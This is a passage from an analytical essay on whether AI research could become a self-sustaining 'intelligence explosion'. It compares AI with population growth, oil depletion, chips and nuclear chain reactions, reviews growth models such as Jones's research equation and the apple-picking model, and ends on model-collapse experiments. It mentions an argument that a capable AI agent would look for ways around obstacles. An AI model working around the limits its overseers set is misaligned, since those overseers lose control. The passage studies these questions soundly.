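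The demographer Dean Spears has a simpler explanation of why the acceleration could not last. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), he points out that the population boomed because fewer children died, not because people had more of them. Once nearly all children survive, there is little left to gain. On this view, the boom consumed a kind of fuel: deaths that sanitation, medicine and better food could prevent. This is compatible with Kremer's account, in which technology explains how people prevented those deaths.

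Spears adds that demographers already knew this in 1960. They had the examples of Sweden, where the death rate began to fall around 1800 and the birth rate followed from the 1860s, and of England and Wales, where the gap between births and deaths had been narrowing since about the 1870s. The pattern didn't show in the world total because death rates were still falling in countries where families remained large. Looking at the countries furthest along would have been more useful than fitting the world curve more closely.

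Forecasters can understand why growth slows and still be unsure of the level at which it will stop. The UN (2024) expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but its projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier.

### Oil in the United States

Oil drilling is a looser feedback loop, in which income from wells pays for more wells, but it depletes a real fuel, oil, which forms far too slowly to replace. Hubbert (1956) forecast in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* when American oil output would peak.

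Hubbert drew annual oil production as a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve is all the oil that anyone will ever extract, so an estimate of that total determines roughly how high and how late the peak can be. He used two estimates. Production would peak in about 1965 with 150 billion barrels and in about 1970 with 200 billion, so a third more oil would delay the peak by only five years.

The later date was correct. American production peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares the 3 billion barrels that Hubbert's higher curve gave for 1970 with the 3.5 billion the country produced. His figure was about 14 per cent too low, but the forecast was still impressive for one made 14 years ahead.

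The curve remained fairly accurate for three decades after the peak. Production ran slightly above it from 1985, which AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, attributes largely to deep-water fields in the Gulf of Mexico and to Alaska, which Hubbert's estimate had left out. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, a dense rock that had previously yielded little. American output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), which forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. The 2025 output amounts to 5 billion barrels a year, two thirds more than the peak of Hubbert's higher curve, which by then had fallen far below that peak.

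Companies could extract more oil at a profit, even though the amount underground had not increased. The amount they can profitably extract depends on technique and price. The EIA credits better drilling, which gets more oil from each well. In March 2026, producers in the main shale basins of Texas and New Mexico needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. The average price rose from $65 in 2025 to $84 over the first eight months of 2026, and they drilled more. Scarcity tends to raise the price, which makes it worthwhile to exploit poorer rock, whereas a fire has no comparable response to a thinning forest.

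Hubbert estimated the stock of oil separately from the growth curve, and his method worked for as long as the industry drew on the kind of oil he had counted. An estimate of fuel will be too low if it leaves out something that could serve as fuel, and people who are running short have the most reason to look for alternatives.

### Chips that took ever more research

The history of computer chips is a closer parallel to AI research, because both may run out of improvements. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) says computing power grew about 60 per cent a year over several decades, or roughly ten-billion-fold in total. This regular doubling is usually called Moore's law, although Gordon Moore's original observation was only about the number of transistors on a chip.

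Each doubling of computing power became much harder to achieve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an analysis of whether AI could improve itself explosively, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. He adds that computing power still doubled more often than the investment did. Each extra unit of effort produced a smaller percentage improvement, but effort grew fast enough to keep computing power growing exponentially.

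Newman emphasises the rising cost of further progress. He compares Moore's law with Wright's law, which came from the observation that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by 20 per cent. At that rate, the total must grow to about 8.6 times its size each time the labour is halved, and eventually nobody can afford the next step. He also notes that extreme ultraviolet lithography, the newest technique for printing chips, was a great achievement but only helped to maintain the old pace. AI that improves AI might likewise only keep progress going.

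Kremer's rough figures suggest that technology in general behaves like this. They imply that when technology doubles, the growth rate a given number of people can sustain falls by about a third. Growth continued because the population kept rising.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that the pace of Moore's law reflects how quickly human engineers overcame each difficulty, and that their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If the engineers ran on the chips they were designing, they would speed up with every generation. Progress would then keep its old pace only if the work became harder just as AI took it over, and he sees no reason to expect that coincidence.

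Newman's reason is that language models learn from human writing, which cannot easily take them beyond human ability, so they may lose their main source of training data at about the point where they could do the research themselves. A reader who worked at OpenAI disagreed, citing mathematics, where people learn from proofs they produce for one another. Another reader pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo far surpassed the best human players. Newman thought open-ended problems could be harder to master this way. The disagreement is about whether machines can generate and check their own training data, which researchers can test, though not with data on chips.

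Chips are a better precedent for rising difficulty than for a closed feedback loop. Engineers used existing chips to design new ones, since nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand, but most of the feedback came through sales of better chips, which paid for human engineers. Those engineers took decades to train, whereas a program can be copied in minutes.

Chess programs' Elo ratings rose linearly while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially, and Princeton CITP uses this to argue that designing machines may have steeply falling returns. The argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Better chess software has also more than made up for weaker hardware. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached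 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power.

### Loops that levelled off too late

Some of Newman's readers objected that feedback loops have already run away several times, citing life, brains and farming. Life spread over a barren planet and filled its air with oxygen, so the Earth's "current form" is the product of an earlier loop. Others replied that 3.5 billion years of single-celled and more complicated life is hardly an explosion. The response was that large-brained animals appeared within the last 10 million years and landed on the Moon within the last hundred years.

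Newman conceded that someone from 20,000 years ago might well think modern life lay on the far side of a singularity, and that some of the feedback loops he had cited are still running. But he had meant that none of them had gone practically to infinity. That defends his claim but makes it less reassuring, because farming displaced most of the people who lived by hunting before it levelled off, well short of infinity.

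His remark that the Earth still exists has another weakness, which is that nobody would be here to discuss a loop that had destroyed everyone. If such loops had wiped out nine in ten inhabited planets, the inhabitants of the rest would look back on a past without any such disaster, just as they would if such disasters were impossible. Survival is therefore very weak evidence about how likely these disasters are. This objection applies only to loops that leave no observers, so the records of fires, epidemics and populations remain useful, as does the argument from finite matter and energy.

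A limit can also be extremely high. The chain reaction in an atomic bomb eventually stops, but Yudkowsky gives it an R of about 2.3. At that rate, a single fission multiplies in 67 generations to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, which is more than a million billion billion. The explosion then disperses and most of the world carries on as before, but this gives Newman little support, because it happens only because a bomb releases just energy, in one place. Multiplying the ability to invent and plan by the same factor would affect far more than one city.

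Yudkowsky also describes a case in which precedent would have given the wrong prediction. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago, by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Anyone judging by those results would have expected the same after the next pull. But Fermi had calculated when R would pass 1, and he announced that this time the number would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. R was only 1.0006, but the neutron count had doubled about 14 times, a 16,000-fold increase.

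Yudkowsky says he does not expect AI to behave like uranium. He argues that each historical curve has its own causes and that AI's curve is not a random draw from past ones, so counting how many levelled off gives no probability that AI will do the same. He recommends looking for a causal model that accounts for all the cases. That is sound advice, but Fermi could measure how neutrons behave in uranium, and nobody has comparable measurements of how hard it is to improve a mind.

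### When a natural case carries over

We can learn about AI research from a fire, an epidemic or an oilfield to the extent that AI research works by the same mechanism. Five questions help to check whether it does. Is the stock of fuel fixed? Does the process use it up? Can the process find a substitute? Does it improve its surroundings or spoil them? How far away is the limit?

| | Forest fire | Epidemic | Oil | AI research |
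|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock? | Yes, during one fire | Nearly, during one wave | The oil is fixed, the usable share is not | Unknown for ideas; chips and data can grow |
| Consumed by use? | Yes | Yes, if recovery brings immunity | Yes | Ideas are not, but each can be discovered only once |
| Substitutes? | None, though embers cross gaps | Only if the germ mutates | Yes, such as shale | Yes, and researchers look for them |
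| Effect on surroundings? | Dries fuel ahead, leaves burnt ground behind | Leaves immune people | Drains fields, pays for better drilling | Produces better tools, leaves harder problems |
| Distance to the limit? | A fuel map gives an upper bound | Calculable from R, roughly | Estimated, and far too low | Unknown |

The answers are nearly the same for the fire and the epidemic. AI research differs from them most on the question of substitutes. Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent will look for a way around an obstacle, unlike the uranium bricks in his nuclear pile example, which do not push the control rod back out.

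Of the three natural stocks, oil is the closest parallel to AI, because people searched for more of it and changed what counted as usable. AI developers already show signs of doing the same. Newman worried in 2023 that they were running out of good human text, and acknowledged in the same essay that they had begun to train models on the output of other models. Experiments will have to show whether such text is a good substitute, and the answer could differ between, say, mathematics and history.

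Even oil is an imperfect guide, because a barrel is gone once somebody burns it, while any number of researchers can use the same idea forever. In that respect AI research resembles Kremer's population model, in which the loop accelerated for thousands of years without consuming the ideas that drove it. Each discovery does leave one fewer idea to find, and researchers usually find the easiest first. So it is reasonable to call undiscovered improvements "fuel" only if we remember that finding some of them can bring others within reach.

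No one has a good answer to how far AI is from the point where its growth saturates. The reader from OpenAI guessed in 2023 that better algorithms alone could bring improvements of at least several orders of magnitude. Newman thought it conceivable that raising intelligence gets steeply harder just beyond the human level. Neither had measurements to support his guess, and the two guesses imply very different futures.

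Precedent justifies confidence that growth in AI will end, since every process in the table has some kind of limit, and so did the world's population. It is little help in predicting how high that growth will go or when it will stop. Pearl set the limit for world population at 2 billion, while von Foerster's formula had no limit. Hubbert, who had the best information of the three, was right for decades and then wrong by a wide margin. Each had a curve that fitted the past well, but missed something that had not yet affected the totals.

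Newman recognised that he could not tell from his argument whether an explosion was coming, and he proposed several things to watch: how much of the research AI does, whether it moves from writing routine code to inventing new methods, how far the best models still depend on human data, and whether running them becomes cheaper. Above all, he would compare the pace of improvement with the resources that go into it. He would count a slowdown as evidence against an explosion. He would also count progress that required exponentially growing investment, because investment cannot grow exponentially forever. Progress in chips required such investment for decades, while computing power increased ten-billion-fold.

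## Growth models of AI research and what plays the part of fuel

Economists usually use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe cases where steady progress takes ever more research, as it did with chips. Most recent economic models of AI that improves AI start from the same equation. It defines precisely what it means for ideas to get harder to find, and it shows how quickly they would have to get harder to find for the loop to slow down.

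### The research equation

Applied to AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency. If a new method gets the same result from half as much computing, A doubles. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive they are. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if it is 0.5. β (beta), which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

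Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 1, doubling the efficiency halves the growth rate that a given group of researchers can sustain. A fixed group would keep making progress forever, but by a smaller percentage each year, so exponential growth needs a growing research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

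People can reuse an idea but can discover it only once, so the fuel in this loop is the stock of undiscovered improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of fuel that is already spent. AI developers have removed duplicated text from their web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

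The fire equations start with a fixed number of trees, but Jones's equation sets no limit on the number of ideas, which are its fuel. Each doubling of efficiency takes more research effort than the last, by a constant factor. Toby Ord of Oxford University notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a by-product of the equation's simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. Jones's equation can therefore show whether the loop speeds up or slows down, but anyone who wants to know where it stops has to add the limit separately.

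The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β. It is unrelated to the r in the waste equations, which stood for the growth rate of the microbes. If r is 1, efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

### When AI does the research

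Suppose AI can do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. If progress then keeps accelerating without more chips or people, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. If they lose nothing by working in parallel, each doubling takes

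2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At an r of exactly 1 this factor is 1, and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Third | 22 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Fifth | 39 | 12 | 7.6 |
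| Tenth | 174 | 12 | 4.2 |
| All ten together | 642 | 120 | 75 |

With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 110 months. The equation must fail before then, as in Solomonoff's example, because real growth can't be infinite. With an r of 0.7, the same thousandfold gain takes more than 53 years.

Duplicated work doesn't move the threshold, but it makes growth on either side of it less extreme. If λ is 0.5, the exponent in the formula is half as large, and an r of 1.2 leads to infinity after about 18 years instead of nine.

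Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 1.4 for training programs to classify images. Tadepalli quotes an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Forethought gives about even odds that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives odds of about 65 per cent for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and 80 per cent for one in which AI and robots build more chips. These odds are judgements that leave aside regulation and other human obstacles.

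So far r has been constant, which assumes that later improvements are no harder to find, relative to the effort already spent, than early ones. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 with each doubling of efficiency, as the better improvements run out. The first ten doublings then take 12, 10.7, 10, 10, 10.8, 12.9, 17, 28, 55 and 156 months. For the first five and a half years, this looks like ordinary exponential growth, and efficiency rises 64-fold. But the eleventh doubling takes 65 years, so efficiency follows an S-curve over time.

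Forethought expects r to drop below 1 eventually in any real system, so accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve. The faster r falls, the smaller that part is. If r fell by 0.01 with each doubling instead of 0.1, growth would keep accelerating until efficiency had risen more than a millionfold. But the third doubling would take only two weeks less than it would with a drop of 0.1, so early measurements would hardly help to distinguish the two cases.

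### A large speed-up below the threshold

If r is below 1, progress slows from its initial pace, but AI could make that pace very fast. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every 12 months and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With no duplicated work, the next doubling takes 1.2 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling after that takes about a third longer than the last. Five doublings still fit into the first year, which is five years of progress at the old pace, and two more take about another year. The pace falls back to about one doubling a year after nearly three years. By then efficiency has risen 256-fold, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace.

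The threshold still matters a great deal in this example, because with an r of 1.2 the equation would reach infinity in 11 months. But even if the loop is not self-sustaining, people might have to adapt to a 32-fold gain within a year.

Duplicated work reduces the initial jump. With a λ of 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress only 3.2 times faster. The jump would also be less abrupt if AI took over research one task at a time.

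The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combines the size of this first speed-up with r, the loss from parallel work and the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers, of which the distance to the limits is especially speculative.

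### The shortest trip round the loop

In the equations above, every small gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a better model before using it. This delay, called the generation time, changes how the feedback loop behaves.

Ord uses the equation dA/dt = A² to compare continuous improvement with improvement in discrete steps. If A starts at 1 and improves continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If A increases by A² only once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but with a fixed generation time A remains finite at every date, however large the gains are. The doubling time can still shrink towards zero, since a single generation may bring many doublings.

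Ord proves that a loop which improves in steps reaches infinity in finite time only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition. The gains must also add up to infinity, though each may be smaller than the last.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the first trip takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit, though ever more slowly. A loop on this schedule can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each trip. But if the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many trips take about 100 months, and gains that shrink as 1/n are enough to reach infinity in that time.

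The generation time seems very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system can quickly redesign its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), but such changes would probably soon stop helping if the model inside stayed the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains. AI might shorten these loops by a large factor, but each probably has a minimum length.

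Ord thinks it plausible that each trip around the feedback loop would keep adding the same percentage even after the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth would then pass through four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as the system approaches some ceiling. Because growth stops accelerating well before it ends, the end of acceleration would not mean that the ceiling was near.

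That ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or from flaws in the first system of the series. The highest ceilings on Ord's list would apply even to a perfect reasoner. It would still need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The matter and energy of the solar system also limit how much reasoning anyone could do here.

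*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) converts a computing facility's power supply, memory and bandwidth into upper limits on how fast its AI can improve. Such limits can rule out infinite growth but still allow very large finite gains.

### More capable or cheaper to run

Jones's equation measures all research in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can speed it up through greater capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, or greater efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

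If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people do the rest no faster than before. Research needs both, so the human tasks limit its output. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing raises research output to only about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, these limits would be two and ten times.

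If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the fixed stock of chips has to be shared among them. The number of AI researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to exceed 1.

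He calculates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading labs about 2.4-fold, so the ratio is just above 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He then uses the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

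To see how uncertainty in these figures affects the result, he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it had the lower returns of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

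Even that result relies on a large extrapolation from test tasks to real research. Ord points out that a model that did every kind of task in the test perfectly could have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. If research depends heavily on such skills, the figure for capability returns is too high.

The efficiency figure combines four sources that disagree widely. One tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and implies that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year. Another counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, and gives about 9 per cent a year. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives returns of 1.4 and 0.1. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth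 did.

Tadepalli's model also omits factors that could change the answer in either direction. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, which may understate its effect. The model also leaves out the chips needed to run experiments, which could overstate the effect.

### Whether researchers can do without more experiments

A researcher with an idea for training a better model usually has to test it, and tests require chips. If a lab suddenly had a million AI researchers and no additional chips, most of them might wait to run their tests. They might also design better experiments, choose them more carefully, and learn more from small ones.

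Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well researchers can substitute for computing. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly labs shift from one to the other when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the threshold for r applies as before. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort, however many researchers there are.

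Once research effort reaches that limit, the feedback stops. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. In that case, human researchers alone could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If β is 1, efficiency would grow linearly, as Monod's *Bacillus* strain did once the amount of one enzyme stopped increasing.

The elasticity estimate uses figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period researchers' pay rose while computing became much cheaper, and labs bought far more computing per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which means researchers and computing substitute for each other easily.

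But AI models also grew enormously over the same years, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needed far more computing. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of such experiments instead of the amount of computing, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing without additional experiments.

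The two estimates support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too weak to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would. The ratio is uncertain even for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later estimate that 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

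Which calculation is more relevant depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size predicts the result, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as fixed, as it would be if AI were no better than people at extrapolating from small tests. If AI steadily improved at this, the improvement would substitute for chips, much as oil companies found a substitute for their old fields.

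### Apples within reach

Jones's equation represents the state of knowledge with a single number, so the number can be the same for a field in which only the easy discoveries are gone and one in which researchers have made equal progress through deep ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) proposes a model that separates these cases. A person and a robot pick apples from the same tree. The robot is quicker and cheaper but can only reach up to a certain height. In the basic model, the person can reach every apple.

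Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. If p and q are the amounts of picking by the person and the robot, in suitable units, the share left on the tree is

h × exp(−p − q) + (1 − h) × exp(−p)

The first term represents the low apples, which both the robot and the person can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only the person can pick. Suppose the robot can reach 60 per cent of the apples and the person has already picked half of the tree at random. The robot can then reduce the share left on the tree from 50 per cent to 20 per cent at most. A second robot of the same height would speed up the picking but would not increase the number of apples the robots could pick in total.

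Each new generation of AI should therefore bring a burst of progress that soon fades, as labs use up the improvements within its reach. Cunningham and Shetty found signs of this in March 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped cut the training time by roughly 11 per cent in total. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, entrants had reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI had contributed to a few recent records, but the examples they describe saved only about 1 per cent each, while one of the best human ideas saved 21 per cent.

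Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent could make progress on such problems equal to between a week and a month of professional work. Running the agent twice did not double that progress. These results show the limits of agents in early 2026, and each new generation can make more progress.

In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows. Suppose it grows one centimetre for every ten apples. If each centimetre of extra reach brings 12 new apples, these make it grow another 1.2 centimetres, and the next step is larger still. If each centimetre brings only eight, the steps get smaller and the robot stops growing. Whether it keeps growing depends on how densely the apples hang just above its current reach. This density plays the role of R in a fire, where each burning tree must ignite at least one more for the fire to keep going. The robot can stop with plenty of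 fruit still overhead, much as a fire can go out in a mostly unburnt forest.

Of all these models, this one treats undiscovered improvements most literally as fuel. Its weakness is that nobody knows the shape of the tree. The basic version also leaves out the possibility that a human discovery could open up new improvements for AI, as if the tree had grown new low branches. It also assumes that robots are plentiful, whereas Tadepalli argues that the cost of running AI researchers is probably the main constraint.

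When only people pick, the apple model can reproduce Jones's equation exactly if the last apples are worth much more than the first. A record of purely human research therefore can't show which model is right. Once AI joins in, additional AI researchers in Jones's equation speed up progress for as long as they keep working, while in the apple model their contribution fades until a better generation replaces them.

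### How strong the loop was in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves open which of these mechanisms is at work. Cunningham and colleagues ask only how strongly each part of the loop responds to the one before. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capabilities by some percentage, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities raises research output by another, multiplying the two percentages gives the strength of that path. They then add up the strengths of all the paths through which efficiency gains speed up further gains. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without additional chips or people.

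They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives returns to research of 1. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if a model one point higher on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They had only a rough figure to compare with this threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model the company released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out at a gain of 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

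The conclusion that the loop was too weak depends on the estimate of how fast efficiency rises. The same paper lists another estimate, tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 per cent. The 9 per cent gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency would only double even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process. Some parts of the work are already close to a limit. For example, a program that uses half its chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might also become very good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without gaining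 the judgement that other research needs.

Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper summarised its findings in a short note (METR, 2026). Besides these limits on what AI can do, they listed possible shortages of data, experiments, and computing to train and run models. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A shortage of computing for training shows how much can depend on the form of an equation. The usual assumption is that capabilities, C, depend on efficiency multiplied by training computing, T:

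C = A × T

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative, in which better software helps only if the lab has enough computing to make use of it:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. If A rises from 10 to 100, C rises tenfold under both formulas. If A then rises to 1,000, C rises another tenfold under the first formula but stays the same under the second. The formulas agree as long as computing stays ahead of efficiency, but they diverge if computing stops growing, which is what a model of a software intelligence explosion assumes.

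Experiments with older AI designs suggest that the first formula is too simple. According to figures Tadepalli quotes, software improvements made language models nearly 7,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of model size. The rest came from changes that help larger models more. If this is true of AI software in general, a fixed supply of chips would severely slow the feedback loop. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for improvements of this kind because they expected more computing power every year. A lab with a fixed supply would have reason to look for other kinds.

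## Experiments in which AI models learn from AI output

AI research needs training data as well as chips and researchers. In 2023 Newman and his readers disagreed about whether AI could produce its own training data once human writing ran short, and researchers have since tested this on small models. A model that learns only from its predecessor's output usually gets worse. A model can improve if something outside it grades its answers, and in some fields it can surpass every human example.

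### Copies of copies

*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to explain why AI models lose rare content when they learn from each other. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, happens not to roll a 2, and then makes a loaded die that matches those ten rolls. The loaded die can never show a 2, and neither can any die copied from it. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number 73 per cent of the time, so this kind of loss doesn't take unusual luck.

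Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, gives the average rate of loss. If each new die is based on N rolls of the last one, the chance that two rolls differ shrinks by an average of 1/N of its value each round. Over ten rounds, it falls from 83 to 29 per cent with ten rolls a round, but by less than one percentage point with a thousand. A larger sample slows the loss, but the die still ends up showing only one number.

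*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline in language models and calls it model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Sampling is the main cause, but a model too simple to fit its data, or training that fails to find the best fit, can also contribute.

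The researchers started with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage of 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each later model trained on the continuations written by the one before it. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34.

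Later generations predicted the articles less well. The paper gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either the size of the increase in perplexity or its starting and ending values. Either way, the later models still predicted the articles much better than the original OPT-125m did. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the real text, performance declined only slightly.

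The later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a fifth-generation model continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of how to detect collapse, found that variety can start shrinking before the output looks repetitive, so people who only read samples may notice too late.

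### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that these experiments mostly threw away old data in each round, whereas in practice AI text piles up alongside human text. They trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from AI. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories, and a fresh model trained either on those alone or on all the stories so far. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out original stories.

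| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, old stories replaced | Round 4, old stories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Keeping the old stories also made the training set larger, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old stories but had the latest model write enough new ones to make the training set just as large. The loss of the smallest model still rose, to 2.18, so the size of the training set explains only part of the gap.

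For a much simpler kind of model, linear regression, they proved that keeping the data limits the damage. If new data replace the old in every round, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, it is

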